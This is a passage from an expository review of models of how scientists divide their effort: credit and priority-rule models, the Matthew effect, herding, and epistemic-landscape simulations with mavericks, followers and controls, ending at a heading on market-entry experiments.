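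Suppose that the two approaches succeed or fail independently and that a second success adds nothing. The best division of the 100 researchers is then 62 on the favored approach and 38 on the long shot. Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances that the favored approach and the long shot succeed. An extra researcher on the favored approach helps the community only when the long shot fails, so the community should multiply that researcher's marginal contribution by 1 − s₂. For the long shot, the factor is 1 − s₁. Under Marge, researchers leave out these factors and divide 57 to 43.

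Under the priority rule, researchers must consider that someone using the other approach might succeed first. If each approach is equally likely to win when both succeed, they multiply their marginal contribution by 1 − s₂/2 on the favored approach and by 1 − s₁/2 on the long shot. The second factor is smaller because the favored approach is more likely to succeed, so some people move to the favored approach. The resulting division, 59 to 41, is closer to the best one than Marge's but does not reach it.

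This calculation assumes that researchers on the winning approach share the credit according to their marginal contributions. If each instead has an equal chance of winning all the credit, as in Kitcher's game, far more people join the favored approach.

| What determines researchers' choices | Division of 100 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses the approach most likely to work | 100 to 0 | 59.6% |
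| Priority rule, equal chance of the credit | 80 to 20 | 66.7% |
| Marge | 57 to 43 | 68.1% |
| Priority rule, credit by marginal contribution | 59 to 41 | 68.1% |
| Community optimum | 62 to 38 | 68.2% |

The priority rule can send either slightly too few people to the favored approach or far too many, depending on how the winners share the credit. But all three reward schemes achieve most of the possible gain, and they differ by less than 2 percentage points. At least in this example, the choice of scheme matters much less than whether rewards fall as an approach becomes crowded.

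Strevens's argument also requires that researchers want credit above all, that they choose from a fixed list of approaches with diminishing returns, and that they know how many people are working on each approach and how its returns change as more people join. The argument shows that the priority rule would be useful under these conditions, but not that scientists adopted it for that reason. Strevens suggests that the rule is part of society's general practice of rewarding people for the benefits they provide.

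### When unfair credit helps

*Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2022) studies a community in which projects differ in importance and difficulty. Each researcher chooses one project and succeeds or fails independently of the others. The most natural rule is to give each project credit in proportion to its importance and split that credit equally among everyone who succeeds at it. Kleinberg and Oren prove that self-interested researchers under this rule will not, in general, choose the division that is best for the community.

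Suppose two researchers can each work on a project of importance 1 or a project of importance 0.6, with an even chance of success on either. If both choose the important project, at least one succeeds three quarters of the time, so the expected output is 0.75. If they divide, it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. But if they share credit equally when both succeed on the same project, both will choose the important one. Each then expects 0.375 of credit, 0.25 from succeeding alone and 0.125 from shared success, while switching to the other project would bring only 0.3.

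Suppose that one of the two researchers is famous and gets all the credit when both succeed. The other expects only 0.25 from the important project and so moves to the less important one, which raises the community's output to 0.8. Sociologists call this advantage of famous scientists the Matthew effect. The community can get the same result by exaggerating the importance of the less important project. If a success there earned 0.8 instead of 0.6, one researcher would expect 0.4 from it and would move. Kleinberg and Oren show that misallocating credit in either way, to people or to projects, can lead self-interested researchers to the best division.

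Someone still has to know how far to distort the credit. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, point out that Kleinberg and Oren's corrections require a central calculation, and that finding the best division is computationally very hard in general. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, add that in some cases Kleinberg and Oren found no way of adjusting credit to produce the best division. The Matthew effect could help a community by accident, but there is no reason to expect it to distort credit by the right amount. However, equal credit always achieves at least half of the best possible output in this model.

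Carmon and colleagues look for a correction that needs no central calculation. They suppose that researchers suffer an extra loss when someone else succeeds at the project they chose, perhaps because their partial work becomes worthless or because they are upset. For researchers of equal ability, a suitable loss raises the guaranteed share of the best possible output from a half to more than two thirds. In the two-researcher example, one researcher would leave the important project if this loss exceeded 0.3.

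This is a reason for caution about "scoop protection", the policy of publishing results even if someone else has just published the same ones. According to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, the journal eLife and all the PLoS journals adopted it to reduce the disproportionate rewards for publishing first. It might discourage hurried, sloppy work. But if every independent discoverer received full credit, both researchers in the example would choose the important project again. Carmon and colleagues describe an extreme case with as many projects as researchers, where everyone is certain to succeed and one project is worth slightly more than the rest. If everyone who succeeds gets full credit, they all choose that project, and the community gets one result instead of one per researcher.

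### Choosing whether to enter the race

In the models discussed so far, every scientist works on some approach to the problem. Bergstrom and colleagues let scientists stay with their ordinary research instead. Those who join the race to solve the problem pay an entry cost and give up some of their usual work. The model combines each scientist's ability and resources into one number, and an entrant's chance of winning is their number divided by the total for all entrants.

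In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol could each try to decode some ancient symbols. Alice has 10 units of ability and resources, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is worth 20, entry costs each person 4, and the entrants together give up other work worth 5. If Alice and Bob enter, Bob expects to gain 1, and Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them. If Alice and Carol enter, Carol expects to gain 0.29, and Bob would expect to lose 0.05 by joining them. Both outcomes are stable, so whether Bob or Carol works on the problem can depend on whom the others expect to enter. Bergstrom and colleagues think Bob is more likely to enter, because Carol would lose more by entering by mistake. If Carol enters instead of Bob, the expected time to a solution is 7 percent longer.

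They also find that letting people publish partial results does not always help a community solve a problem faster. Some researchers may take the credit for the easy stages and then leave, though they would have stayed to the end if credit came only from the full solution. Others may never enter. Sharing every piece could only speed up work on Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle because the number of helpers was fixed, but sharing can slow the work down when it changes who takes part.

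### What researchers would need to know

A chemist who wants to join the less crowded approach needs to know how many people are using each one. Muldoon and Weisberg tested how much this matters by simulating 500 researchers who choose between two projects under Marge. The projects have the same ceiling and reward, but one is harder and needs more people to get near the ceiling. The researchers sit at random points on a 35-by-35-unit surface whose opposite edges join. The distance between two researchers represents how hard it is for them to communicate. Each researcher counts the people on each project within a certain radius, calculates the expected reward from each project, and moves to the better one. The simulation repeats this ten times so that the division can settle.

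At a radius of about 24 units, everyone can see everyone, and the simulation matches Strevens's predictions. Most of the 500 work on the harder project because it needs more people. As the radius shrinks, people move to the easier project. At 12 units or less, most of them work on it, and below 7 units nobody works on the harder one.

The simulated researchers make this mistake because they count only the colleagues they can see, which at a radius of 7 is about 60 of the 500. They therefore think the easier project has few people on it and would benefit greatly from one more. The same thing would happen in Kitcher's example, where the favored approach should have a lead of about 14 people. Researchers who could see only a tenth of their colleagues would keep joining it until they saw a lead of 14, which would take a real lead of 140. Since there are only 100 researchers, all of them would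 join it.

Real scientists know they haven't met all their colleagues, and could use the ones they know as a sample. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt this would work, because people mostly know others who work on similar things and have no good way to find out how large their field is. I think not knowing the field's size is a smaller problem than they suggest. In Kitcher's example, researchers who knew the right proportions but thought the community was half its real size would divide 64 to 36 under Marge, and those who thought it was twice its real size would divide 53 to 47. Both are close to 57 to 43. A biased sample could distort the division more, though not necessarily toward the popular approach. A chemist who knows mainly X-ray users would overestimate how many chemists use X-rays, and so have more reason to switch to another approach.

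Muldoon and Weisberg then let every researcher see all the others' choices again, but gave them different beliefs, correct on average, about how easy the projects were. These differences put between 1 and 7 percent of the 500 researchers on the wrong project when the projects were similar in difficulty, and between 2 and 12 percent when one was much easier. In each case too many people chose the easier project. But with only 50 researchers, even the smallest disagreement moved about 17 percent of them from the easier project to the harder one.

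The size of these effects is uncertain. The preprint of the paper gives the return function as

P = K/(1 + e^(−rN))

where K is the ceiling, N is the number of people on the project and r is how easy it is. With N = 0 this equals K/2, so a project that nobody works on already has half its maximum chance of success. The formula also has diminishing returns from the first researcher onward, although a footnote implies that it does not. A constant may be missing. That would make little difference to the best division of 500 people, who bring both projects far along the curve, but could matter a lot at small radii, where researchers see few colleagues and base their choices on the beginning of the curve. There is also a problem with the widest disagreement, in which beliefs about the harder project have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Unless the program excludes negative values,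 about one researcher in six believes that adding people to the project makes it less likely to succeed.

When Muldoon and Weisberg combined limited vision with different beliefs, the division became worse at most radii of vision but better at very small ones, where the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. They do not report a simulation of the priority rule, but they argue that it would make the division worse because it pushes people toward the project more likely to succeed, which already has too many people.

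Kitcher had anticipated the complaint that nobody knows these probabilities. He replied that scientists do have a rough sense of when too many or too few people are using a method, and that precise numbers are an idealization of it. That sense may be enough if their impressions of the proportions are roughly right, but it is not enough if each scientist reacts only to the few colleagues whose work they know.

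### Herding

Researchers can also crowd onto one approach when they know exactly what everyone else is doing. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, considers several ways this could happen under the priority rule. He defines *herding* as one research program having many more people than the optimum. In one case, scientists are biased toward a program that makes predictions, and more of them join it than its merits justify. He thinks a braking effect may reduce the bias but cannot remove it.

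Crowding is such a brake in Kitcher's prize game. Suppose all 100 researchers believe that the favored approach has a ceiling of 0.7 and the long shot 0.2, when the ceilings are really 0.6 and 0.3. Competition for the prize still leads 11 of them to choose the long shot, compared with 28 if their beliefs were correct. The community's chance of success is 72 percent, 9 points lower than with correct beliefs but 12 points higher than with nobody on the long shot. Competition for credit therefore reduces the harm from a shared error. It doesn't give anyone a reason to correct the error, since researchers who all overrate the favored approach think 11 people on the long shot are already enough.

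### Replication and recognition

The argument for the priority rule assumes that the first success settles the matter. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), the philosopher Felipe Romero objects that many published findings may not hold up when repeated, and that the rule systematically discourages scientists from checking them. If half of all announced successes are wrong, a second independent success raises the chance that at least one is right from 50 to 75 percent. The second success is then worth half as much as the first, or more if the two results agree, but the priority rule gives it almost no credit.

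This objection hardly affects problems like Kitcher's molecule, where everyone can recognize a correct answer, but it is serious for other problems. A defender of the priority rule could keep it for choosing between approaches and reward replication separately. They would then have to decide how much to reward replication, which depends on how often first results are wrong.

The rule also works only if researchers expect to receive the credit they have earned. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that individual scientists, rather than a central body, give out most scientific credit, and they credit whoever they first hear about. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that quantum mechanics could not rest on a deterministic theory with hidden variables, but almost nobody noticed. John Bell found the same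 flaw in 1964, when physicists were more interested, and got the credit.

Rubin and Schneider simulated a network of 100 scientists in which newcomers tend to form links with people who already have many. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time, and the others credit whichever one they hear about through their nearest contacts. A discoverer wins the prestige if two thirds of the community gives them credit. Members of the group that had been in the field longer won 42.3 percent of contests against members of a newer group, lost 16.7 percent and tied the rest, although both groups were equally good at science. The newer group's disadvantage disappeared over time if it grew to half the community, but could last indefinitely if it remained at a tenth and people strongly preferred links within their own group.

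In a further simulation, Rubin and Schneider let newcomers choose between two research programs according to each program's chance of success and how often people from their own group had recently received credit there. The community began at its best division, 70 to 30, but soon moved away from it, even when people had little preference for their own group. Rubin and Schneider measure the damage by counting the people on the wrong program, which overstates it. With their return functions, the chance that at least one program succeeds is 92.2 percent at the best division and 91.7 percent if twenty people move in either direction. The unfairness to the newer group is much larger than the loss of discoveries.

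Unequal recognition might even lead more people to work on a long shot. Rubin and Schneider suggest that less established scientists may avoid a promising program because better-known colleagues there would get the credit. They see this as a possible inefficiency. But if the priority rule would otherwise put 80 people on the favored approach when the best number is 62, some of these moves would improve the division, though the scientists who moved would be worse off.

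### Different standards of merit

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, everyone agrees on what counts as a success, but supporters of rival theories often disagree about this. Suppose that only the people who use an approach accept its standards, and that a prize's value is proportional to the number of people who admire the winner. With n people on an approach, each has one nth of its chance of success, but the prize is worth n times as much. These two effects cancel, so each person's expected reward rises with the approach's overall chance of success as more people join, and crowding no longer drives anyone away.

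With the usual 100 researchers, everyone would stay on whichever approach they all started on, even if it was the long shot. A model with several standards can therefore have several stable outcomes, including bad ones, whereas a model with one standard has a single good one. This would not affect the search for the molecule, and outsiders such as doctors or engineers can sometimes judge which of two theories is more useful. It is more of a problem when supporters of different theories disagree about which questions are worth answering.

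### Cautious careers and risky ones

Credit affects both who stays in science and what they work on. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that the growth and decline of research groups can select for conservative work even if nobody prefers it. A group that succeeds with a safe, repeatable method can teach it to students, who start successful groups of their own. Someone who succeeds with a risky idea may have nothing comparable to pass on. Cautious groups could then become more common over several academic generations, even though a single risky success earns a great deal of credit.

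*How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) describes a pressure in the other direction. In its model, scientists choose between safer projects and projects that are more valuable if they succeed, and the most valuable successes win a limited number of prizes. If everyone takes the same risk, anyone can get ahead by taking slightly more. In a large community where everyone has to compete, as young researchers do for jobs, they end up choosing projects whose chance of success equals the share of people who can win. If there are prizes for a quarter of them, they all choose projects with a one-in-four chance of success. In small communities, even mild competition has a surprisingly large effect. When there are prizes for all but one researcher, most still choose a project whose chance of success is lower than the share of people who can win.

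Established scientists can choose not to compete for space in elite journals. Suppose an elite journal has room for papers from a quarter of the community, and ordinary journals accept any successful study. If an elite paper is worth twice as much as an ordinary one, half the researchers choose projects with an even chance of success and the other half choose projects that are certain to work. If it is worth three times as much, three quarters choose projects with a one-in-three chance. If it is worth at least four times as much, everyone chooses projects with a one-in-four chance.

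These two arguments are compatible, since Gross and Bergstrom describe what people choose when they want to win and O'Connor describes whose students carry on. But scientists can take more risk without working on neglected approaches. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, projects differ only in how likely they are to succeed and how valuable they would be, so a hundred scientists who each take a one-in-four chance could all be relying on the same assumption.

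## Simulations of researchers exploring unknown ground

Kitcher's chemists know roughly how likely each method is to succeed before they choose one. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulate researchers who know nothing about an approach until they or someone else has tried it. Their simulated community also has a different goal. It wants many important results, so success with one approach doesn't make the others pointless. The search for a molecule's structure ends when someone finds it, but most research topics have no such end. For example, after one group of chemists made artificial DNA bases, a second group built them into a strand of DNA and a third computed the electronic properties of the new molecules.

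### The landscape and the three rules

An *epistemic landscape* is a map on which each point represents an approach, and the point's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. Neighboring approaches differ only slightly. Weisberg and Muldoon's map is a grid of 101 by 101 squares whose opposite edges join, so a researcher who walks off the right side reappears on the left. About four fifths of the squares have a height of zero. The rest form two smooth hills, one slightly higher than the other.

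The simulated researchers start on random flat squares, facing in random directions, and each takes one turn per cycle. Visiting a square uses no resources and always reveals its true height. Heights never change, and all researchers judge them in the same way. Each visit leaves a mark that others can see, like a publication. The researchers choose their next square by one of three rules.

*Controls* ignore everyone else. A control steps forward one square. If the new square is higher than the last one, the control steps forward again. If the new square is equally high, the control waits for the next cycle, but 2 percent of the time it steps in a random new direction instead. If the new square is lower, the control goes back and picks a new direction at random.

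*Followers* look at the eight squares around them. If someone has visited one that is higher than their own, they move there. If some are visited but none of those is higher, they move to an unvisited one, or stop if there is none. If all eight are unvisited, they pick one at random.

*Mavericks* first compare their present square with their previous one. If the present square is lower, they go back and pick a new direction. Otherwise they move to a neighboring square that nobody has visited, choosing at random if there are several. If all eight neighboring squares have been visited, they move to a higher one, and if none is higher they stop.

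A maverick differs somewhat from a researcher who backs a long shot. In Kitcher's models, everyone has judged the long shot less promising. In these simulations, nobody has an opinion about an unvisited square, and mavericks only avoid repeating what others have done.

### The original results

Weisberg and Muldoon first measured how long a group took to find both peaks, running each simulation 100 times. A group of ten controls found both peaks within 50,000 cycles in 95 runs. The median time was 2,553 cycles, but the slowest of these groups took 43,004. If a cycle is one day of research, the median group took seven years and the slowest took 118. In the other five runs, all ten controls had apparently climbed the same peak.

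Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, taking 80 cycles on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in only 12 percent of runs.

Their second measure was *epistemic progress*: of the approaches with any importance, the share that at least one researcher had visited. A group of 400 mavericks reached 0.90 after 200 cycles. A group of 400 controls reached 0.24 after 500 cycles and 0.69 after 10,000. A group of 400 followers had reached only 0.17 after 1,000 cycles, and had stopped making progress long before then. Most followers who started far from a hill never reached one.

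### Is a mixture best?

Weisberg and Muldoon concluded from these simulations that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised epistemic progress after 500 cycles from 0.07 to 0.15, an increase of 114 percent. Adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 0.17 to 0.28, an increase of 65 percent. The article prints these increases as 214 and 165 percent, apparently because it gives each new figure as a percentage of the old one.

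Weisberg and Muldoon argued that the mavericks must have stimulated the followers, because the same ten mavericks added 0.11 in the larger group but only 0.08 in the smaller one. Their other figures make this doubtful. Ten mavericks with no followers reached 0.12 in 500 cycles, which is more than either increase, so the squares the mavericks visited themselves are enough to explain the gain. In another test, one maverick joined 400 followers and the group visited 232 more squares in 1,000 cycles. A maverick who enters a new square every cycle could also visit that many alone.

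Groups of only mavericks did much better than the mixed groups. A hundred mavericks reached 0.55 after 200 cycles, while a group of 100 followers and ten mavericks reached 0.15 after 500. Weisberg and Muldoon's case for a mixture therefore depends on two further claims.

Mavericks plausibly cost more than followers because they can't borrow techniques and equipment from people doing similar work, but the simulations don't include costs. Adding 100 followers to ten mavericks raises epistemic progress from 0.12 to 0.15, whereas adding 90 more mavericks raises it to at least 0.55. Each extra maverick therefore adds about sixteen times as much progress as an extra follower, so followers would be better value for money only if a maverick cost more than about sixteen times as much.

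The other claim is that followers are useful for exploring the whole map, including the unimportant parts. Checking apparently worthless approaches has some value when nobody knows where the important ones are. Counting squares of zero height, a group of 400 followers visited only slightly more than 1,000 squares, about three each. Replacing a tenth of them with mavericks roughly quadrupled that total. But Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, points out that all-maverick groups did best on this measure too.

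### Errors in the program

The controls were also suspiciously slow, with a median time of 2,553 cycles to find both peaks. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) compared them with ten researchers who wandered at random over the flat ground and walked uphill once they reached a hill. These random walkers had a median of 141 cycles. Even ten researchers who walked in straight lines and ignored height had a median of 1,430.

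The cause was that the program's rules differed from the article's. In the program, a control on flat ground stood still 98 percent of the time, while mavericks moved every cycle, so the comparison mostly measured how long the controls waited.

The followers got stuck because of one wrong symbol in the program. They were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the program also let them move to one that was equally high. When a follower alone on flat ground takes a step, the only visited square nearby is the one they just left, which is equally high, so they go back, and they keep moving between the two squares forever. Only followers who started next to a hill ever climbed one, which is why the few groups that found both peaks needed just 56 cycles on average.

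Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the simulations again.

| Group | Runs that found both peaks | Average cycles when they did | Epistemic progress after 200 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mavericks | 75% | 121 | 0.08 |
| 10 followers | 79% | 123 | 0.07 |
| 10 controls | 100% | 107 | 0.19 |
| 100 mavericks | 100% | 54 | 0.37 |
| 100 followers | 100% | 52 | 0.23 |
| 100 controls | 100% | 42 | 0.67 |

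The controls, who ignore everyone else, now did best on every measure. The mavericks did worse than in 2009, when 100 of them reached 0.55, even though Alexander and colleagues report errors only in the other two rules.

Alexander and colleagues also counted separately the squares that followers and mavericks visited. A hundred followers alone visited 23 percent of the important squares in 1,000 cycles. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers visited 21 percent. The whole group did better only because of what the mavericks found. If anything, the followers hindered the mavericks, since 50 mavericks visited 19 percent of the important squares alongside 100 followers and only 12 percent alongside 400.

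The corrections make the argument from cost more reasonable. A hundred mavericks still made more progress than 200 followers (0.37 against 0.29), but a follower who costs a third as much as a maverick might now be worth having. But controls do better than both, and nobody has suggested that controls are expensive.

### Different approaches or different rules

Alexander and colleagues note that "division of cognitive labor" can mean either that researchers work on different approaches or that they choose their approaches in different ways. Kitcher's prize-seekers all choose in the same way and still spread over both methods. A community could therefore need researchers on its long shots without needing researchers who choose differently.

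To show how well identical researchers can do, Alexander and colleagues programmed a "swarm" based on models of how fish and birds move in groups. In one version, each researcher swerves away from anyone who comes too close and otherwise walks straight. A hundred of these researchers found both peaks in a median of 37 cycles, compared with 54 for mavericks and 41 for the corrected controls.

However, each swarm member on a hill had a 1.5 percent chance per cycle of sensing the direction of the nearest peak, an ability the other researchers lacked. Swarm members also keep walking after they reach a peak, while the others stay there, so Alexander and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups' epistemic progress. And researchers who keep away from one another closely resemble mavericks, who keep away from one another's past work. The swarm is good evidence that a community can manage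 without a mixture of rules, but it is no evidence that researchers can manage without spreading out.

### A replication

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote the simulation in another programming language. They got similar results to the original, with mavericks first, controls second and followers last. This rules out a fault in the original software. They deliberately copied the followers' rule from the original program, including the wrong symbol, so the results don't show that the original rules were correct.

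They then tried two other kinds of follower. Those that moved only to higher visited squares made about ten times as much progress as the original followers. Those that could also move to equally high visited squares, but never to one they had visited themselves, made about fifteen times as much. Both kinds did better than the controls.

That last result contradicts Alexander and colleagues, whose corrected controls did far better than their corrected followers. The results probably differ because Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto corrected only the followers. Their 400 controls made about as much progress as the original ones at every stage, so they were probably still standing still most of the time.

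The two teams also disagree about whether mavericks help followers. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto think they do, because mixed groups made more progress as the share of mavericks rose. But they report only totals for the whole group, which would also rise if mavericks found more than the followers they replaced. Alexander and colleagues provide better evidence by counting the two types separately, at least for this landscape and these rules.

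### When a mixture does help

Thoma thinks the original rules were a poor description of scientists even without the errors. Followers spend much of their time repeating others' work, though the model gives no credit for a second visit. An economist who admired John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* would build on the book, not write it again. The researchers are also extremely short-sighted, since they can see only the next square. If 200 cycles represent the 33-year lifetime of a specialized field, each cycle lasts about two months, and researchers would be unaware of work they could be doing themselves in four months.

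Thoma replaces mavericks and followers with *explorers* and *extractors*, both of whom avoid repeating others' work. When others have been active nearby, explorers go to the unvisited square farthest from the squares those others have visited, and extractors go to the unvisited square closest to the best one someone else has found. In untouched territory, explorers climb hills much like controls, and extractors wander. Thoma also varies how far researchers can see and move in one cycle, and measures success by the share of the map's total importance the group has found, so higher squares count for more.

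When researchers could see and move only one square, mixing explorers and extractors did not help. After 50 cycles, a group of 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the total importance, while a group of 20 explorers and 20 extractors had found 8 percent. The mixed group took a very small lead only after about 300 cycles, when 90 percent had already been found.

At ranges of three squares or more, mixed groups did best, followed by groups of only extractors and then groups of only explorers. The benefit of mixing grew with the range, up to the ten squares that Thoma tested in detail. Mixed groups also produced more consistent results. After 150 cycles at a range of ten, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for all-extractor groups and 3.1 for groups with 40 percent explorers.

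Thoma's explanation is that extractors must notice a successful explorer to follow one. With a range of one square, they notice an explorer only if it passes right beside them. This could be why Alexander and colleagues found that mavericks did not help followers, who also see only the neighboring squares. Thoma always changes sight and movement together, so her simulations can't show whether a community needs researchers who read widely, researchers who can change direction quickly, or both.

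When researchers could move anywhere on the map, all groups made slower progress than at a medium range, though mixed groups still beat uniform ones. Once someone had found the higher hill, the extractors all went there and neglected the lower one.

The explorers also face the incentive problem that Kitcher and Strevens studied. At a range of ten, each extractor found more than four times as much as each explorer, so anyone who wanted to make important discoveries would choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel research may make up the difference, but her model doesn't include them.

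In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) tested what happens when new ground takes longer to explore. Researchers had to wait ten cycles whenever they entered an unvisited square, and he measured their average height after 200 cycles. Under this delay, an even mixture of mavericks and followers did better than mavericks alone, because the followers could use paths that the mavericks had already opened. A mixture of followers and controls, with the controls' rule corrected, did slightly better still. If new ground takes long enough to explore, a community can therefore benefit from followers, as Weisberg and Muldoon argued, but the researchers who go ahead of them need not be mavericks. Average height is also a questionable measure, since a group would score highest if everyone stood on the same peak, with no division of labor.

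### Rougher ground

On two smooth hills, anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches a peak. Real topics probably also contain dead ends, which are approaches that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist elsewhere. A landscape with many such small peaks is called *rugged*.

Alexander and colleagues used the *NK landscape*, a kind of rugged landscape that biologists developed to study evolution. Each approach is a list of N yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. If K is zero, a researcher can improve each choice separately and will reach the best approach. If K is large, changing one choice alters the value of many others, and researchers often get stuck at an approach that would get worse if they changed any one choice.

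In these simulations, a researcher reverses one choice at a time and keeps the change if it helps. In some, everyone else then copies any change that helped. When the values of different combinations of choices were random, copying made almost no difference. With 96 choices that each depended on four others, the average final score was 0.70 without copying and 0.72 with it. When similar combinations had similar values, final scores were again nearly the same, but researchers who copied needed about 280 steps instead of almost 1,000. Whether learning from others helps therefore depends on how value varies across combinations, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can know this for a real topic.

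These researchers do poorly on random landscapes partly because they copy one piece of a colleague's approach without the pieces that made it work, and don't check whether it helps them. Pöyhönen objects on different grounds that the top of an NK landscape is usually the best answer to a single problem, so it is fine for everyone to end up there. Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape contains many approaches that complement one another, so a community that has gathered on one peak has failed to divide its labor.

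Pöyhönen's own model deals with this by letting researchers use up an approach. Each cycle a researcher spends on a square removes a fixed share of its remaining height, and the group's success is the total height it has collected. At 1 percent per cycle, one researcher needs about 500 cycles to collect nearly all of a square's height.

Researchers in this model can see everyone else on the map, but must walk to reach them. A researcher whose last step led downhill looks for a colleague who is higher up, and divides the difference in height by the number of steps between them. If the result is above the researcher's personal threshold, they set off toward that colleague. Otherwise they look for higher ground nearby. Pöyhönen calls researchers with a threshold of about 100 *individual learners* and those with a threshold of about 1 *social learners*. If a colleague stands on a peak of height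 1,000, an individual learner on flat ground will join them only from less than ten steps away, while a social learner will come from anywhere on the map.

On smooth hills, the type of group hardly mattered. After 400 cycles, 50 individual learners had collected 40.5 percent of the total, 50 social learners 40.1 percent, and a group with a wide range of thresholds 41.1 percent. When Pöyhönen added 200 small bumps, individual learners collected only 7 percent because they kept getting stuck. Social learners collected 15 percent because they would walk downhill for a while to reach a successful colleague. The group with varied thresholds collected 13 percent.

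The social learners' weakness appeared later, when they had used up the hill they had all gathered on and nobody knew where the other one was. With 100 bumps on the landscape, replacing ten of the 50 social learners with individual learners clearly improved the results after about 500 cycles. One of the ten was usually still on the neglected hill, and the social learners could follow that researcher there. Pöyhönen found that 10 to 20 percent individual learners worked best in these conditions, and that with more, too many researchers got stuck.

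That percentage depends on the settings. When squares ran dry ten times as fast on the landscape with 200 bumps, individual learners reached 41 percent, social learners 34 percent, and a group with a wide range of thresholds 45 percent. On much rougher landscapes, every group did badly and success depended largely on luck.

### Recent models

Some newer models drop the assumption that everyone sees the same landscape. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) uses NK landscapes on which scientists can judge the same approach differently. Climate scientists do this, for example, when some want to predict global averages and others want to simulate one region. The paper measures success by how well each scientist's final approach meets that scientist's own standards, averaged over the community.

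In Michelini and Osorio's simulations, communities whose scientists had different standards gained a great deal when they shared every approach they had tried, even those they thought worthless, because an approach useless to one scientist may be just what another needs. But in many models with shared standards, communities do better on hard problems if scientists share less, because they then take longer to settle on the same approach. Under some conditions, scientists with moderately different standards even ended up more satisfied than scientists who all had the same ones. In Kitcher's prize game, different standards could trap a community on one approach, because researchers gained admirers by staying together. Michelini and Osorio's scientists don't compete for admirers, so their disagreements lead them to look in different places.

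In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) study what happens when scientists take advice from AI tools. An approach is again a list of yes-or-no decisions. In the search for a new drug, for example, the decisions could include which animal to test it on and how to analyze the data. Each scientist can explore only the decisions in their own specialty, but can copy the whole approach of a more successful colleague or ask an AI tool about the computational decisions.

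A tool that gave every scientist the same computational advice helped only if scientists used it moderately and if their computational decisions had little to do with their other decisions. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar approaches and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations also helped only when the two kinds of decisions had little to do with each other. Advice that took account of each scientist's other decisions helped with a much wider range of problems, because a good method of analysis for one project may be a bad one for another.

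Others have changed the map or the researchers on it. *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) replaces the grid with a network of citations, using settings from real papers in one field of cell biology. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) uses an epistemic landscape to describe AI agents that search a large set of cancer data. These agents cannot see the true height of an approach and must rely on changing beliefs about it.

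### Which results hold up

In *Argumentative Landscapes*, Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) recommend judging landscape models as a family and treating each one as a contribution to an argument. The models with two main hills are similar enough to compare directly.

| Model | Landscape and conditions | Group that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and Muldoon | Smooth hills, original program | All mavericks |
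| Alexander and colleagues | Smooth hills, corrected versions of the original rules | All controls |
| Thoma | Smooth hills, range of one square | All explorers, for most of the run |
| Thoma | Smooth hills, range of three squares or more | Explorers and extractors |
| Pöyhönen | Smooth hills, delay on new ground | Controls and followers, slightly ahead of mavericks and followers |
| Pöyhönen | Smooth hills that run dry | Hardly any difference |
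| Pöyhönen | Hills with 100 bumps that run dry | 80–90% social learners, 10–20% individual learners |

The best share of mavericks, or independent researchers, can be anything from a tenth to everyone, depending on how far they can see, how rough the ground is and what counts as success. Mavericks are therefore not always superior, and no single proportion of them is always best. Nobody has measured these conditions for a real field, so a funder could not use these models to work out how many mavericks to support.

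A more robust result is that researchers who all go to the best place anyone has found tend to miss other good places. Thoma's extractors neglected the lower hill when they could see the whole map, Pöyhönen's social learners lost track of the second hill, and the scientists who all took the same advice from an AI tool settled too early. These models differ in their rules, landscapes and measures of success. In each case, results improved when something made researchers respond differently to the same information, such as a few people who ignored most of it, a limited range of vision, or advice that suited each person's project.

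Independent researchers also seem to help others only if the others can see and use what they find. In the models where mixing helped most, researchers could notice a discovery from several squares away. They couldn't do this in the corrected version of the original model, and the followers gained nothing.

Group size also matters. Groups of 100 researchers found both peaks in every run under all three corrected rules, within about 55 cycles on average. The choice of rule mattered much more in groups of ten, where about a quarter of the maverick groups and a fifth of the follower groups missed a peak.

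All the two-hill models may underestimate the need for mavericks, because they scatter researchers over the map at the start. That gives the community a good division of labor before anyone has made a choice, and controls do well partly because they don't disturb it. Real researchers usually begin close to their teachers. If 100 controls all started at the foot of the same hill, they would probably climb it and leave the other unexplored. A few people who avoided familiar ground could then make a large difference. None of the articles on the two-hill landscape reports results from such a start.

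## Experiments on how people divide themselves between options

In Kitcher's prize game, some chemists leave the popular method because crowding has lowered their own chance of winning. Economists and psychologists have tested whether real people respond to crowding, mostly with a simpler game in which each player decides whether to enter a market. Entrants earn less as more people enter, while staying out always pays the same.

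### Entering a crowded market

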